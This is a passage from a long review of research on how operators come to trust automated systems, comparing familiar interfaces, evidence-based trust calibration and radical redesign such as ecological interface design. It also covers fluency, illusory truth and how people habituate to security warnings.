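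In the second study, eleven design students who knew a lot about cars and eleven who did not rated 20 medium-sized models. Novelty mattered more than typicality in both groups. Expertise made no significant difference, though a real difference could easily go undetected in groups this small. In the third study, students compared every pair of 14 telephones, and the researchers calculated each phone's typicality from its average similarity to the others. This measure and novelty together explained 60% of the variation in attractiveness, compared with 56% when students rated typicality directly. The similar results make it unlikely that people were simply calling the phones they liked typical.

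A designer of automation need not trade typicality directly for novelty, because a new function can stand out in a layout that otherwise stays the same. But the participants were judging pictures of products for their looks, and did not have to rely on the products for anything. *The joint effect of typicality and novelty on aesthetic pleasure* proposes that typical products satisfy a need for safety and novel ones a need to explore. If that is right, people doing dangerous work might lean further towards the typical. Chen, Whitfield and colleagues (2025), in *Categorization and Aesthetic Preference*, still consider it an open problem why typicality matters more in some cases and novelty in others.

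*Universal Principles of Design* distinguishes typicality, which is how recognisable a thing is, from familiarity, which is how often a person has seen it. A control room may have an unusual forty-year-old panel that its operators know by heart. Replacing it with a typical modern one would be a large change for them.

### A familiar front on an unreliable machine

The obvious objection is that automation can resemble what operators know without being reliable. If a manufacturer puts a good controller's panel on a bad controller, operators will transfer their trust to it along with their skills.

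Some evidence suggests that presentation can raise trust in this way. *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* describes an experiment in which 16 people flew a simulator while an automated aid advised them on engine faults. The aid was right about either 60% or 80% of the faults. One version gave five seconds' warning before it offered advice and waited for the person to finish each step, while another interrupted and hurried them. At the same level of reliability, people trusted the first version more and, in this experiment, also diagnosed more faults correctly with it. They did almost as well with the first version at 60% reliability as with the second at 80%. The experiment varied the aid's etiquette, not its familiarity, but it shows that trust can rise without any improvement in the advice.

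Defenders of continuity can reply that safety also depends on operators, who catch more failures when their expectations are correct. Suppose an old-style controller fails ten times a year and its operators, who know the signs, catch nine of the failures. A new one fails only six times a year, but its displays are unfamiliar and the operators catch three. The new controller is more reliable, but it leaves three failures uncaught instead of one.

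This is a good reply, but it has limits. The advantage shrinks as people learn the new displays, and disappears once they catch five failures out of six. It also depends on the new machine failing in the way the old one did. *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* makes a similar point about the *Royal Majesty*. A human colleague who had lost the satellite signal would have told the officers, so they took the lack of any obvious warning to mean that all was well.

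### What continuity predicts

If this view is right, a familiar interface should reduce operators' doubts mainly where their existing skills and expectations still apply. Any extra trust that comes from processing fluency, the ease of taking in information, should be small or fade once operators see errors. Operators who know what normal performance looks like may check the automation less often, but they should notice abnormal performance sooner.

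Software users are likely to accept features added gradually more readily than a complete redesign. Their complaints about a redesign probably reflect real losses of speed and accuracy as well as change aversion, the often short-lived dislike of changes to a familiar product. When an employer replaces a whole interface, the most practised operators should have the most trouble at first.

By the logic of negative transfer, new behaviour should be more dangerous behind an unchanged panel than behind one that looks new. This prediction is the most awkward for manufacturers, because shared pilot ratings, which let pilots move between similar aircraft with little retraining, give them a reason to keep a cockpit looking the same.

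## The view that trust should rest on evidence of performance

Operators may trust a new controller because it looks like the old one, but that only helps if the controller is good. Lee and See begin their advice to designers with "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." By that standard, a display that made operators trust a poor controller less would be a success. People who take this view object to treating resemblance as evidence of performance, not to familiar designs themselves.

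### What counts as evidence

Lee and See distinguish information about performance, process and purpose, and all three can serve as evidence. Process includes whether the automation's algorithms suit the situation, and purpose includes whether the operator is using the automation for a task its designers intended.

For a cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead, performance might be a record of two years' commuting without trouble, process a radar that tracks moving vehicles and ignores stationary ones, and purpose motorway driving. A driver who knows only the record may expect the car to brake for a lorry parked in the lane, but one who knows how the radar works will not. A driver who knows the system is meant for motorways will at least be wary of using it in town.

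A good record is also weak evidence about rare failures. A machine that fails on average once in every 1,000 uses still has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 uses without a failure. An operator who has seen 3,000 successes therefore can't confidently rule out a failure rate of nearly 1 in 1,000, which may be far too high for a ship or an aircraft. Knowledge of process can partly make up for this. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had years of good performance as evidence, but probably did not know what their alarm could miss.

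Lee and See add that trust tends to be steadier when it rests on several kinds of evidence. They take this from research on trust between people, where someone who understands a partner's motives is less shaken by a lapse.

### How appearance gets in

One of the three ways people take in information about an automated system is analytic. They reason from evidence to a likely outcome, much as in a Bayesian count of successes and failures. This takes time and attention, and Lee and See think accounts of trust as pure calculation overstate what people can manage.

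The analogical route is to judge by category. People trust an engineer they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the profession. Reputation and gossip work similarly. People respond more slowly to warnings that often prove false, but James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that a rumour understating the rate of false alarms could counteract this.

The affective route to trust is through feeling. In a 1997 gambling experiment by Antoine Bechara and colleagues, healthy players had skin reactions ahead of risky choices, and began to avoid those choices, before they could say which ones were risky. Lee and See think feelings influence reasoning about trust more than reasoning influences feelings.

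Judging a system by category or feeling is quick and often right, but features that have nothing to do with how well the system works can also affect the judgment. In a survey of more than 1,400 people by B. J. Fogg and colleagues, a street address and photographs of the organisation made websites seem more credible. Similarly, Yeh and Wickens reported in 2001 that people trusted and relied on automated target cues more when the images were more realistic. Ockerman found in 1999 that pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly if it came with detailed pictures.

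Designers can use the same routes to convey evidence. Montgomery and Sorkin varied the brightness of several information sources according to their reliability, and people gave more weight to the more reliable ones without having to work out any probabilities.

### What designers should show

Lee and See want displays to include the automation's past performance, broken down by situation. They also want designers to explain what the automation is for and where it applies, and to show intermediate results so that operators can follow how it reached its answer.

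Training should cover how reliable the automation is, how it works, and in which situations it performs better or worse. Lee and See cite work by Anthony Masalonis in which such training brought trust in decision aids for air traffic controllers closer to the aids' varying reliability. In another study they cite, pilots who knew that a display's predictions of aircraft movements were not fully reliable divided their attention sensibly between those predictions and the raw data.

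Basing trust on evidence of performance can conflict with using the best algorithm, because a very accurate controller may be too complicated for anyone to follow. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable controller may sometimes do better overall, because operators can tell when to rely on it. Defenders of familiar design make much the same argument for a controller whose failures operators know how to catch.

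### A confidence display for icing

Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or its tail, and the two can call for nearly opposite responses. An aid that correctly identifies where the ice is helps pilots a great deal, but pilots who follow an incorrect one can do worse than pilots with no aid.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots would use a decision aid better if it showed them a continually updated measure of its confidence in its ability to do the task. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 also saw the confidence measure.

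The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if it wasn't working. A pilot who picks the wrong response can still recover by reversing it in time.

This is good evidence by the standards of the field, since the participants were experts and the experiment measured what they did as well as what they believed. But only 15 pilots took part, and the neural network that supposedly ran the aid was fictional. The experiment therefore supports giving pilots useful confidence values, but does not establish that a real network can produce them.

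It is easy to work out how useful confidence displays need to be for the hypothetical aid from earlier, which is right in 90% of 80 routine cases and 60% of 20 unusual ones. The operator alone is right in 75% of each. Suppose the aid shows low confidence in 20 of the 100 cases, and the operator takes over only in those.

| Low-confidence cases that are unusual | Total right |
|---|---|
| All 20 | 87 |
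| 10 of 20 | 84 |
| 4 of 20, as expected by chance | 82.2 |
| No display, operator always relies on the aid | 84 |

An operator who takes over an unusual case gains 0.15 correct answers on average, and one who takes over a routine case loses the same amount. The display helps only if more than half of its low-confidence warnings fall on unusual cases. If the warnings fall at random, the operator would do better without the display.

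### What else researchers have tried

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 papers on matching people's trust to what a system can do. Without help, people generally trusted reliable systems more than unreliable ones, but in some studies the difference was too small, so they overtrusted the poor systems and undertrusted the good ones. In one study, people thought a system that had dropped from perfect to 80% reliability was worse than one that had been at 80% all along.

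Attempts to help people calibrate their trust had mixed results. Siddartha Khastgir and colleagues told drivers what an automated car could and could not do. The drivers' trust rose, even in a less capable car, and they had fewer accidents in that car. Several studies found that uncertainty or confidence displays improved calibration, but some displays increased workload, and unreliable uncertainty cues led to overtrust. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* describes an earlier study in which showing high uncertainty reduced trust, and another in which confidence percentages had little effect on reliance when people also knew the model's overall accuracy.

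Explanations of how a system works were no more dependable. In one experiment they helped only with unreliable systems, and in another they helped less as the task got harder. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw more of a model's workings were worse at catching its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

In a pothole detection task, Okamura and Yamada tested a system that gave people a cue only when they seemed to be relying on it too much or too little. People who received these cues did better than those who saw information about the system's performance all the time.

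Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who are not operators. Wischnewski and colleagues counted 61 laboratory and 40 online studies but no field studies, and only eight of the laboratory studies explicitly recruited experts.

Another weakness is that most researchers measured calibration only by checking whether people trusted a good system more than a bad one. People who rate their trust at 80 out of 100 for a system that is right 60% of the time, and at 95 for one that is right 75% of the time, would pass this test. But if the ratings mean percentages, they overtrust both systems by 20 points. A correlation between trust and accuracy would not reveal this overtrust either.

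A third method compares people's behaviour with the best possible behaviour. Theodore Jensen and colleagues worked out how many images people should hand over to an automated aid. In one condition, handing over 18 counted as overtrust and handing over 10 as undertrust. This method comes closer to what matters, but people may also hand over images just to save work.

### Telling people about a weakness

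In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested how disclosing an AI system's limits affected trust among 418 adults in the UK. Explainable AI (XAI) shows users some of the basis for its outputs. Each person judged 15 predictions about whether a skin lesion was melanoma. Alongside each image, they saw a melanoma score, a reliability score based on how well the case matched the system's training data, and a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction. They rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. The tenth of participants who estimated accuracy best could earn a £1.50 bonus, so no one gained simply by giving high or low ratings.

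Five groups received different introductions. The first saw no example predictions, the second saw confident examples, the third saw unconfident examples, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction even though the lesion was the same.

Trust averaged 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 among people who knew about this weakness, and 0.67 among those who saw no examples. But these groups differed in more than the warning. A fairer comparison is between the warned group and people who saw one example of each kind without a warning, and the difference in trust between those two groups was not statistically significant.

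Ventura and colleagues conclude that the predictions people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each person had one of five sets of cases, and the set accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and the AI's performance, while the introduction added about 3%. The 31% probably exaggerates how much people noticed, because most of the performance benchmarks differed between sets, so the gap would have varied even if everyone had given identical ratings. In the trust ratings themselves, the set accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introduction for 5.4%.

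The researchers found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases, though they could not reliably fit the model that would have tested this directly. Participants also had no correct diagnoses to compare with the predictions. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots could see whether their response to the ice was working, which may be one reason the evidence they received helped them more.

### Is trust the right target?

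Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately, accepting its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. How often people agree with the AI doesn't show this either, because they may have reached the same answer on their own.

Many of the 22 studies reviewed ask people for an answer before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong.

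Suppose a person and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 70 and both are wrong on 10. Only the AI is right on another 10, and only the person is right on the last 10.

| What the person does when they disagree | Final answers right | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 80 | 0 | 1 |
| Always switches | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| Chooses correctly 8 times in 10 | 86 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

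The first two people are equally accurate but rely on the AI in opposite ways. Neither can tell good advice from bad, which a questionnaire might not show.

This is a sound objection to studies that stop at a questionnaire. It applies less to Lee and See, who treat trust as only one cause of reliance. Trust ratings can still help explain behaviour, because someone who never switches may either distrust the AI or be overconfident, and the two problems need different remedies. The new measures also require the person to give a first answer, which an operator watching an autopilot doesn't do.

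Raees and Papangelis also classify showing an AI's uncertainty as having no effect on appropriate reliance. They cite only one study for this, and 20 of the 22 studies used novices, so it is weak evidence against the icing result. The methods they list as helpful include cognitive forcing, such as making people commit to an answer before they see the advice.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, raise a more basic objection with the example of a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

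Benk and Sokol argue that calibration suits "small-world" problems, where people know the options and possible outcomes. It needs a correct answer to compare the AI's output with and a standard that stays the same. "Large-world" problems may have neither, and people's goals can change as they use the AI. Benk and Sokol would rather people and AI systems work out together what the problem is and how to approach it. They think focusing on whether to accept a recommendation gets in the way.

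Benk and Sokol's title is stronger than their argument. They accept calibration for well-defined, "small-world" problems, such as whether milk has reached 70 degrees, and note that the idea arose to help operators in industrial settings. But defenders of calibration can't rely on such problems alone, because Lee and See think trust matters most when something unexpected happens that procedures don't cover.

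They could also reply that the hiker's trust lacked functional specificity. If the tool had made clear that it ranked paths by length and ignored the weather, the hiker could have trusted it only about distance. That would help a hiker who then thought about shelter, but not one who never considered turning back, and on that point Benk and Sokol seem to be right.

A more practical difficulty is that people may not have time to judge an automated aid when they need it. Pilots who gave feedback on prototype aids for choosing a diversion airport wanted a guarantee that the aids were trustworthy, and did not want to judge them during an emergency. Training can let people do some of that judging in calmer conditions. Lee and See also accept that automation should have final authority over some decisions that a person would have too little time to make.

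### What the calibration view predicts

Supporters of calibration would expect a familiar or easily read presentation to raise people's trust in a system by more than it deserves. Supporters of continuity expect any such effect to be small or to fade once operators see errors. The two sides disagree most about cases where operators can't easily see the errors, because supporters of calibration would expect the extra trust to last.

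Operators can sensibly check a reliable machine less often, but they need to check more often when it is likely to fail. A display of the machine's current confidence should help them do this, unlike a single figure for overall reliability.

People can like a version of software that serves them worse, so gradual change would not be better than a redesign just because users accepted it more readily. When an employer replaces operators' interfaces, their success should depend more on whether they have practised with the new interface, including in situations it handles badly, than on how different it looks.

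Both sides expect trouble when a system's behaviour changes but its control panel looks the same. Calibration supporters would consider changing the panel's appearance only a start, because it alerts operators to a change without explaining it. Operators would also need to know which function had changed, and to stop counting that function's earlier successes as evidence of how well it works now.

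## The view that some improvements need a complete redesign

Operators can know a display thoroughly and trust it as much as its record warrants, yet still lack information it has never shown. Some researchers think small changes rarely supply that information, because each update starts from the existing screens. When the gain is large enough, they favour radical redesign, which replaces an interface's layout, controls or way of working all at once.

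Users give designers little reason to redesign an interface completely. *Dips and Ceilings* (Scarr, Cockburn and colleagues, 2011) describes people who stay in a "beginner mode", choosing commands from menus long after typed commands would have been faster. The menus are good enough, and switching would slow people down at first. If a company asked these users what to improve, they would probably talk about the menus.

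### Showing the physics of the plant

Traditional control rooms mostly have one indicator for each sensor. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, argue that this fails operators when an unforeseen event occurs. Designers usually pick a set of possible faults and work out what information each one requires. This method can't cover faults outside the set, and Vicente and Rasmussen consider unforeseen events the main cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems.

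Their alternative, ecological interface design, displays the physical constraints of a process, meaning the relationships that hold as long as everything works. If a tank takes in 10 litres of water a second and lets out 8, the volume in the tank should rise by 2 litres a second. If it rises by only 1, water is escaping or a sensor is wrong, even though each of the three readings may look normal by itself. A display could put a bar for the inflow next to a stacked bar for the outflow and the rise. The bars match while the constraint holds. Here the stacked bar would be visibly shorter, so an operator could see the problem even if the designer had not foreseen a leak.

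Designers find the constraints by describing the plant at five levels: its purpose, its flows of mass and energy, its general functions, its individual components, and their appearance and location. An operator who sees that the plant is missing its target can follow the links between levels down to the few components that could be the cause.

The method also accounts for how people use displays. Vicente and Rasmussen review evidence that people prefer acting on familiar cues to slow, laborious reasoning about the process. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people to judge the chances of failure from an incomplete diagram, and both novices and technical experts tended to ignore the missing categories. An ecological display should therefore let operators work from cues, but tie each cue to a constraint.

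At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators used the water level in one vessel, the pressurizer, to judge how much water was in the reactor's cooling system. The level was a valid guide in normal conditions but not once the coolant began to boil. The operators kept relying on it and thought they had plenty of water. Vicente and Rasmussen think the display should have let them see directly that the coolant had reached its boiling point. Adding one indicator might have done this without a complete redesign, but someone would have had to know beforehand which indicator to add.

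### Trials in simulated plants

Vicente and Rasmussen report a first test on DURESS, a simulation of a plant with two reservoirs. One interface showed the settings of the components and the variables that operators had to keep on target. The other added higher-level information about how the process was working. People watched the plant for 25 to 30 seconds at a time and then said what, if anything, was wrong. The fuller interface improved fault diagnosis, mainly for people with expert knowledge of the theory. Accurate diagnosis was associated with good memory for the higher-level variables, but not for the component settings.

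Participants in that test did not control the plant. In the six-month study in *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, people started up, tuned and shut down a later version of the plant, DURESS II, and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. Those with an ecological interface detected and corrected faults faster overall, and diagnosed them more accurately, than those with a traditional piping diagram, although individuals differed substantially.

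*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) describes a more realistic trial, run in a nuclear simulator with six licensed two-person crews from a plant identical to the simulated one. The crews used three kinds of display for the turbine side of the plant: a computerised version of the original wall panels, an improved version with some extra graphics, and ecological displays. Each crew worked through six scenarios, and plant procedures covered the faults in only three of them. An expert scored the turbine operators against solutions prepared in advance, and the researchers adjusted the scores for workload.

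The ecological displays had a marked advantage only in scenarios that procedures did not cover, and only before the first alarm. They did not help operators deal with the same faults after the alarm, although the theory had predicted that they would. Other differences were negligible.

This is unusually direct evidence because the improved panels were an incremental update, and they did not help crews detect unforeseen faults as well as the redesign did. But each average came from six observations, and this pattern accounted for 12% of the variation in scores. The crews had trained for six hours the day before and had an hour's refresher, so the trial could not measure their first hours with the new displays.

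The redesign was also incomplete, since all three displays had the same alarm screens and the same general layout and style of interaction. In the first DURESS test, the better interface contained everything in the plainer one. The experiments therefore support changing what a display shows more strongly than changing everything at once. Even people who build ecological displays have reservations about them, and *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, written 25 years after the method appeared, acknowledges several usability concerns.

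### The dip and the ceiling

Practice usually improves performance quickly at first and then more slowly, up to a ceiling. Scarr and colleagues represent a change of interface as two of these learning curves, with a dip in performance where the second one starts. The new interface may have a higher ceiling, but people perform worse at first and may give up before they benefit.

Scarr and colleagues built Blur, a program that adds typed commands to ordinary Windows software, to make the dip smaller. When someone clicks a button, Blur briefly displays the command's name, which the person can type next time. Twenty people rearranged shapes in PowerPoint, repeating each task 12 times. Using Blur was optional, but all of them had used it by the fifth attempt. Their first attempt after switching took 20.9 seconds on average, compared with 20.5 for the attempt just before. When the experimenters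 later asked them to use Blur as much as possible, they averaged 6.8 seconds over the last four repetitions, 17% faster than with the normal controls.

These figures probably understate the dip and overstate the gain. Most people switched to Blur in the first two attempts, when they would have been getting faster with the mouse anyway, and they needed three attempts with Blur to match their mouse times. The fastest Blur times came after the mouse trials, so some of the 17% may come from practice with PowerPoint. Blur also kept the old interface, which suggests that raising peak performance does not always require replacing it.

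Rosman, Ramamoorthy and colleagues, in *On User Behaviour Adaptation Under Interface Change* (2014), found a much deeper dip when they had people steer a ball through mazes. An arrow key moved the ball 20 pixels, while an arbitrary sequence of four keys moved it 120, or 30 per keypress. People who changed from arrows to sequences slowed down sharply over the next 20 mazes, but over the following 20 they were faster than they had been with the arrows. Another group tried both methods in every round before choosing one, and it took about ten rounds for 80% of them to choose the sequences.

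An intermediate method reduced the dip in performance. It used three keys to move the ball 80 pixels, and the first two were the same as in the four-key method. People who used this method for 20 mazes later did better with the four-key method than people who had used the four-key method for those 20 mazes. Designers may do well to introduce a redesign in stages, even when they know exactly what the final design should be.

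Whether a temporary drop in performance is worth it depends partly on how often people do the task. For example, a task might take 10 seconds on the old interface and 7 + 11 × 0.95^n seconds on the new one, where n is the number of times the operator has already done the task on the new interface.

| Use | Time on the new interface | Running total compared with the old interface |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18.0 s | 8 s lost |
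| 10th | 13.9 s | 58 s lost |
| 27th | 9.9 s | 84 s lost |
| 50th | 7.9 s | 53 s lost |
| 72nd | 7.3 s | 1 s gained |
| 200th | 7.0 s | 380 s gained |

The new interface becomes faster than the old one after 26 uses, but it takes about 72 uses to make up the lost time. An operator who does the task 20 times a shift reaches that point in the fourth shift. One who does it once a week needs more than 16 months, and one who does it once a year needs 72 years, even if they forget nothing between uses.

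Although this seems to count against ecological design, whose clearest benefit is in rare events, operators use the same display every day and can learn to read it long before a rare fault occurs. Noticing such a fault early may also matter far more than a few seconds.

### The top of the wrong hill

Norman and Verganti (2014), in *Incremental and Radical Innovation*, compare step-by-step design to climbing a hill blindfolded. The climber feels the ground in every direction, moves to the highest spot within reach, and stops when every direction leads down. This method finds the top of that hill but can't show whether there is a higher hill elsewhere. Design teams work similarly when they test small changes on users and keep the ones that help.

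Suppose a control room scores 70 out of 100 with its old display and old procedures. It would score 60 with only a new display, 55 with only new procedures, and 90 with both. A team that tests one change at a time will reject each one and stay at 70.

Norman and Verganti think radically different designs come from new technology or a new idea of what a product means to people. The new design is often worse than the old one at first, and needs many small improvements to overtake it. Most radical attempts fail altogether. Norman and Verganti cite a consultant's estimate of 96%, which is a reason for caution when replacing a control room.

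Norman, one of the originators of user-centred design, looked for a radical innovation that had come from studying users and found none. This is weak evidence because it depends on which cases he considered and what he counted as radical. He counted electric lighting, but Hargadon and Douglas use Edison's system to argue for familiar design. Both readings are reasonable, since the technology was new but the service imitated gas lighting.

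In *Incremental Radical Innovation*, Langrish (2014) objects that ridges often connect what look like separate peaks, so small steps can lead from one peak to another. Norman and Verganti reply that this works only if the ridge never goes down.

A redesign has to happen all at once only if nobody can find a series of steps that each improve the system. In the control room, the first step might be to put the new display beside the old one, the second to learn the new procedures, and the third to remove the old display. If these steps raise the score to 72, then 80, then 90, each one is an improvement.

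In *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (2018), van Paassen, Borst and colleagues describe the ecological method as suitable for a "revolutionary" approach. But they say new cockpit displays must at first be added to the existing ones because of standard instruments, training and certification. One of their displays takes a new approach to avoiding other aircraft, showing pilots which combinations of speed and heading would bring them too close. The calculation uses relative velocities, which most pilots are not used to, so the designers converted the result into terms pilots already knew, the aircraft's own speed and heading.

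### Moving the dip off the job

An obvious objection to a redesign is that operators perform worse while they learn it, which in a dangerous job may cause harm as well as delay. Suppose operators make 2 errors per 1,000 uses of an old interface. With the new one, they make 10 per 1,000 during their first 100 uses and 1 per 1,000 afterwards. Each operator can expect to make 0.8 extra errors in those first 100 uses, and needs another 800 uses to make up for them. In a plant with 50 operators, the first 100 uses by each operator will produce about 50 errors instead of 10.

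Supporters of redesign can reply that operators can get through the dip in a simulator, where errors harm no one and practice can be quick. In the timing example, the first 26 uses take less than six minutes in total, so an operator who has practised recently need not be slower even at a once-a-year task. Employers can also run the old and new interfaces in parallel for a while, so that operators can check one against the other and return to the old one if they get lost.

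This works well for tasks that trainers can rehearse, but less well for faults nobody has thought of. Operators may also revert to old habits in an emergency, because practised responses are hard to stop. Running the old and new displays in parallel gives operators two displays to watch, and those who can keep using the old one may never learn the new one, like the people who stay with menus.

### What a redesign should achieve

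If supporters of redesign are right, a familiar display should make operators overconfident mainly about faults it does not show. Such faults are rare, so ordinary experience would seldom correct that overconfidence. A display that makes broken constraints stand out should help operators catch more faults, even when they check a reliable plant less often.

If this view is right, software users will work more slowly with a redesign at first and complain about it, partly because they are slower and partly because they dislike change. Frequent users will later work faster than people who kept the old version, though occasional users may never benefit. Ratings from the first week would therefore be a poor guide to whether the redesign is an improvement.

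When an employer replaces operators' interfaces, most errors should occur soon after the change, and there should be fewer where operators practised on the new interface first. Performance should then rise above its old level, most clearly in unforeseen situations. If performance only returns to its old level, the replacement was not worth the disruption, even if the changeover went smoothly.

Supporters of redesign would also expect trouble if the automation's behaviour changed but the panel stayed the same. They would want the display to show the limits within which the new function works, so that operators could see when the process was approaching those limits. They would not consider a new colour or a warning notice sufficient.

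## Does familiar presentation lower doubt more than it should?

An operator who knows a control panel well may have good reason to doubt it less. Supporters of continuity and supporters of calibration disagree about how much a familiar look lowers doubt beyond what that knowledge justifies, and for how long. Psychologists have studied several ways this could happen, mostly using words, statements and pictures rather than machines.

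### Liking what one has seen before

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that the more often people see a neutral thing, the more they like it. Psychologists call this mere exposure. In one experiment he showed students characters that looked like Chinese writing, some as many as 25 times, and asked them to guess how favourable the meanings were. They guessed more favourable meanings for the characters they had seen more often. In 1989 Robert Bornstein combined 208 experiments on mere exposure and found a modest correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking.

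Zajonc thought that people associate novelty with uncertainty, and regard things they have met before as safe unless they have bad memories of them. Surveys seem to support this, since people see less risk in technologies and investments that are more familiar to them. But Song and Schwarz (2009) point out in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky* that these people may also know more about them. A pilot with ten years in one type of aircraft, for example, is familiar with the cockpit and also understands it. To separate familiarity from knowledge, Song and Schwarz used only things that nobody had met before, and varied how familiar those things felt.

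### Names that are hard to say

Familiar presentation can lower doubt through processing fluency, the ease with which people take something in. Familiar things are usually easy to take in, so people tend to mistake ease for familiarity, even when the ease comes from a clear typeface or good contrast. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found in 1999 that people were more likely to accept a statement as true when its colour made it easy to read.

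Song and Schwarz asked 20 students to imagine reading food labels and to rate ten invented additives from 1 (very safe) to 7 (very harmful). All the names had twelve letters, but five were easy to pronounce, such as Magnalroxate, and five were hard, such as Hnegripitrom. Additives with hard names averaged 4.12 and those with easy names 3.70, a difference the researchers reported as 0.75 standard deviations. In a second experiment, 15 students also rated the additives with hard names as newer, which partly accounted for the difference in perceived harm.

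A third experiment, on amusement park rides, suggests that a feeling of novelty explains the results better than dislike of the awkward names. Students who imagined feeling unwell rated rides with hard-to-pronounce names as riskier, but students looking for excitement rated the same rides as more adventurous. If the students had simply disliked the names, they should have found the rides less exciting.

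The finding that things with hard-to-pronounce names seem riskier has not held up well, so it is weak support for the idea that a panel seems safe because it is familiar. Bahník and Vranka (2017), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky*, reproduced the effect with the original ten names but not with newly invented ones, except when the hard names were also longer. Hard new names seemed more novel than easy ones, but no more harmful.

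The original names may therefore have differed in some way besides how easy they were to pronounce. Hnegripitrom might sound nasty for some other reason, and testing more students on the same ten names would not reveal that. An experiment that compared one familiar control panel with one unfamiliar panel would have the same problem, however many operators took part.

### Repetition and belief

The evidence on repetition is much stronger. People rate statements they have seen before as truer than comparable new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) tested 567 people immediately after they first saw a set of statements, and then a day, a week and a month later. Repeated statements were rated 4.52 for truth on average, compared with 4.14 for new ones. The effect appeared at all four intervals but shrank over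 time.

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature. After correcting for this, they estimated that repeating a statement raises its truth rating by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

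Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising with repetition, although the second viewing made the most difference. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports that repetition also makes the source seem more credible. Displaying "system normal" every hour might therefore make both the message and the controller seem more credible, but these experiments did not test machines.

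Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition affected even judgements about facts people knew, so expertise may not protect an operator from this effect. There are two possible explanations. People may search their memory first and rely on how easy a statement feels to process only when they find nothing, or they may rely on that ease first and search their memory only when a statement does not feel easy.

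Let K be the chance that someone retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the chance that ease leads them to answer "true", and G the chance that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. The chance that they call a false statement true is then:

knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose an expert has a K of 0.9 and a G of 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.2. If knowledge comes first, the expert's error rate rises only from 5.5% to 6%. If ease comes first, it rises from 14.5% to 24%. Training would protect operators well in the first case but much less in the second.

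Fazio and colleagues found that the ease-first model fitted their data better than the knowledge-first model. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) revised both models and found that the existing data were not enough to choose between them. In a new experiment with 198 people, repetition raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results much better.

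That is fairly good news for experts, but in a second experiment, with 126 students, a helpful hint before each statement made answers much more accurate without reducing the effect of repetition. Someone who has just read the relevant fact can still find a claim more convincing when it is repeated.

Some precautions seem to work. Ye and colleagues found that the effect of repetition depended partly on what people did when they first saw a statement, and they recommend having people judge its truth then. They also describe a study in which the label "disputed" had little effect on belief in false information, while "false" removed the effect of repetition. If this carries over to displays, telling operators that a reading is invalid should work better than telling them to be careful.

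### Warnings that people stop seeing

Familiarity can also lower doubt by reducing attention. Habituation is a decline in response to a repeated stimulus. An operator who has habituated to a warning may not trust the machine any more than before, but is less likely to notice a reason to doubt it.

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply at the second viewing. An earlier brain-imaging study by Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that activity also declined for pictures of ordinary software, though less than for warnings.

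Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), followed 15 people over a five-day working week. Each day they lay in a scanner and looked at 260 images for three seconds each, while a camera tracked their eyes. The images included 20 warnings that always looked the same and another 20 that appeared in four versions: with a symbol, on a red background, jiggling, or growing larger.

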